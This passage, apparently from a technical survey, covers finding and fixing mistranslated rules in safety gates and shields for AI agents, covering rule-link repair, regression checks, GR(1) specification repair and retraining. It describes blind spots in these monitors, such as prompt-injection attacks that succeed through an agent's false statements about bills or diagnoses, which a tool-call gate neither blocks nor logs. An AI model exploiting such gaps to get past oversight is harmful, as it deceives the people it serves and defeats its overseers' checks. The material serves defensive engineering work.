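The list should include whole kinds of behavior that the shield doesn't check. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, though the gate admitted no calls that changed anything during those attacks. The harm came from what the agent told people, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A gate that checks only tool calls can't prevent this, and its log won't show it.

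A reviewer can use the number of refusals under each rule to decide where to start. When one rule accounts for 84% of the refusals, most of the gate's effect depends on the translation of a single sentence. In the airline gate, the confirmation rule accounts for 61% of the refusals, and the rule on which bookings a customer may cancel accounts for another 23%. An error in either would matter far more to customers than an error in a rule that fires twice a year, although the rarely triggered rule may protect against something worse.

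If the same team wrote both the compiled rules and the measuring rules, the report should say so, and someone outside the team should check a sample of the record against the policy. The sample should include actions that neither set of rules flagged, because the three missed retail violations were among those.

### Correcting the rule

When a report exposes a mistranslation, the safest correction is usually the smallest one that works. A NOMOS rule links one condition to several tools, and one link can be wrong while the others are right. Deleting the whole reversed telecom rule, for example, would also have removed its useful protection on the tool that resumes a phone line. Yu and colleagues therefore repair individual links between rules and tools.

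Removing a link still leaves the original sentence without a rule, so somebody has to translate the telecom sentence about overdue bills again, the right way round. LeanGuard has such a rule, which stopped 61 payment requests.

Other errors need different repairs. To fix the retail confirmation rule, the builder has to add a link to the tool that changes addresses. The rule for basic economy tickets needs a new condition that compares the old flights with the new ones. Changing its links wouldn't fix it, because the same tool changes both cabins and flights.

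Recompiling the whole policy is riskier than correcting the one faulty rule, because a language model may translate other clauses differently the second time and break rules that were right.

#### Rerunning old cases

Any correction can introduce a new error, so the builder should run the new rule on old cases before switching it on. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, built this step into a gate that revises its own rules. After each batch of agent actions, the gate learns which of a sample of them it should have allowed or refused. It then updates itself as follows:

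1. A language model proposes edits, such as adding a rule, narrowing one, or splitting one in two.
2. A program rejects any version with invalid rules, or with two rules that could give opposite verdicts on the same action.
3. The program runs each remaining version on the cases that the current rules got wrong and on those they got right.
4. It gives each version one score for repairing old failures and another for preserving old successes, and picks the version whose lower score is highest.

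After these updates, 3.8% of previously correct decisions had become wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the four other learning methods. Rerunning old cases seems to help, although the systems differ in other ways too. It doesn't prevent every regression, because step 4 can select a change that introduces a few errors if it fixes enough others. A builder who is correcting one safety rule needn't accept those new errors and can examine every changed verdict.

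Correcting the rule should change some verdicts. If the old cases were labeled using the faulty rule, rerunning them will make the correction look like a regression, so somebody has to relabel them from the source sentence. Nguyen and colleagues' gate has no source sentence. It learns from feedback, so it can come to match its reviewers' verdicts without matching any written policy.

Their gate also requires evidence before a new rule takes effect. With the default settings, a rule needs at least 13 cases in its favor if there are none against it, and about 32 if there is one. That is sensible for a rule that a model has guessed from examples, but not for a corrected rule about a rare and serious hazard, which might then need 13 near-accidents before it applied. The sentence stating the constraint is already sufficient reason to apply the corrected rule.

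For a small shield, the builder can check the correction completely by comparing the old and new tables of permitted actions. Replacing the red-only rule with the correct one changes five entries at the crossing. The new shield blocks stepping out at amber and allows four actions that the old one blocked. The person who wrote the sentence could review all five changes in a few minutes.

### Automatic repair of assumptions

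Some shields can already repair their own specifications, but they solve a different problem. The method in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* uses GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. One of its examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. The specification has two guarantees:

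- *G(highwater → X pump)*
- *G(methane → X ¬pump)*

It also assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the repair goes through these steps:

1. A monitor detects the broken assumption.
2. A learning program loosens the assumption until it fits what happened, in this case by dropping it.
3. Another program checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees. It can't, because the pump would have to be both on and off.
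4. The learning program loosens a guarantee. The first one becomes *G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)*, so the pump stays off when there is methane.

In simulation, when water and methane occurred together, the learner with the repairing shield kept the rules in every test episode, while the learners with fixed shields broke them in every episode. The test measured compliance with the same repaired guarantees that the repaired shield enforces, so the perfect score shows that the repair and the shield functioned, but not that the new guarantee was the right compromise. The researchers loosened the flooding rule because they judged running the pump when methane was present to be more dangerous.

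A mistranslated rule may never trigger this kind of repair, because the environment can behave exactly as expected. The repair also only loosens the specification. The researchers prove that every trace that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones, so the method can't tighten a rule that is too permissive. It might loosen one that is too strict, but only if a broken assumption happened to make that rule impossible to keep.

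Suppose a translator had dropped the ¬ from the methane rule, making it *G(methane → X pump)*. This is an easy slip, and the paper prints the rule that way when it describes one of the fixed shields, almost certainly by mistake. When high water and methane occurred together, the repair would drop the assumption and check the guarantees. Both guarantees would now require the pump to be on, so the check would pass, the guarantees would stay unchanged, and the repair would succeed with the pump running in methane.

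### Retraining the agent

Correcting φ changes the shield immediately, but an agent trained under the old shield keeps the behavior it learned. The robot trained under the red-only rule, for example, would have to find a new way across.

The repair experiments offer some indirect evidence of how much this matters. In the mine, the agent had trained before water and methane ever occurred together. Once they did, the shield had to replace the agent's action at about 19% of time steps, so compliance often depended on the shield.

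The same paper tests agents in a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. One agent trained under a shield built for slow oxygen loss, and the shield adapted when oxygen began to fall faster. Another trained from the start under a shield built for the faster rate. Neither ran out of oxygen in the tests. The second agent earned more reward on average, 75.6 against 58.8, but with only five training runs each, the difference could be chance. Both tests changed the environment rather than correcting a translation, so they suggest only that retraining may recover some performance.

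The corrected shield should stay on during retraining, since the agent has to explore alternatives it never learned to handle safely. A language-model agent may not need retraining, but its builder should delete any stored explanations of the old rule, or the agent could keep following them. The builder should then watch how often the shield intervenes. If it still intervenes constantly after the agent has had time to adapt, someone should compare the new formula again with the sentence it translates.
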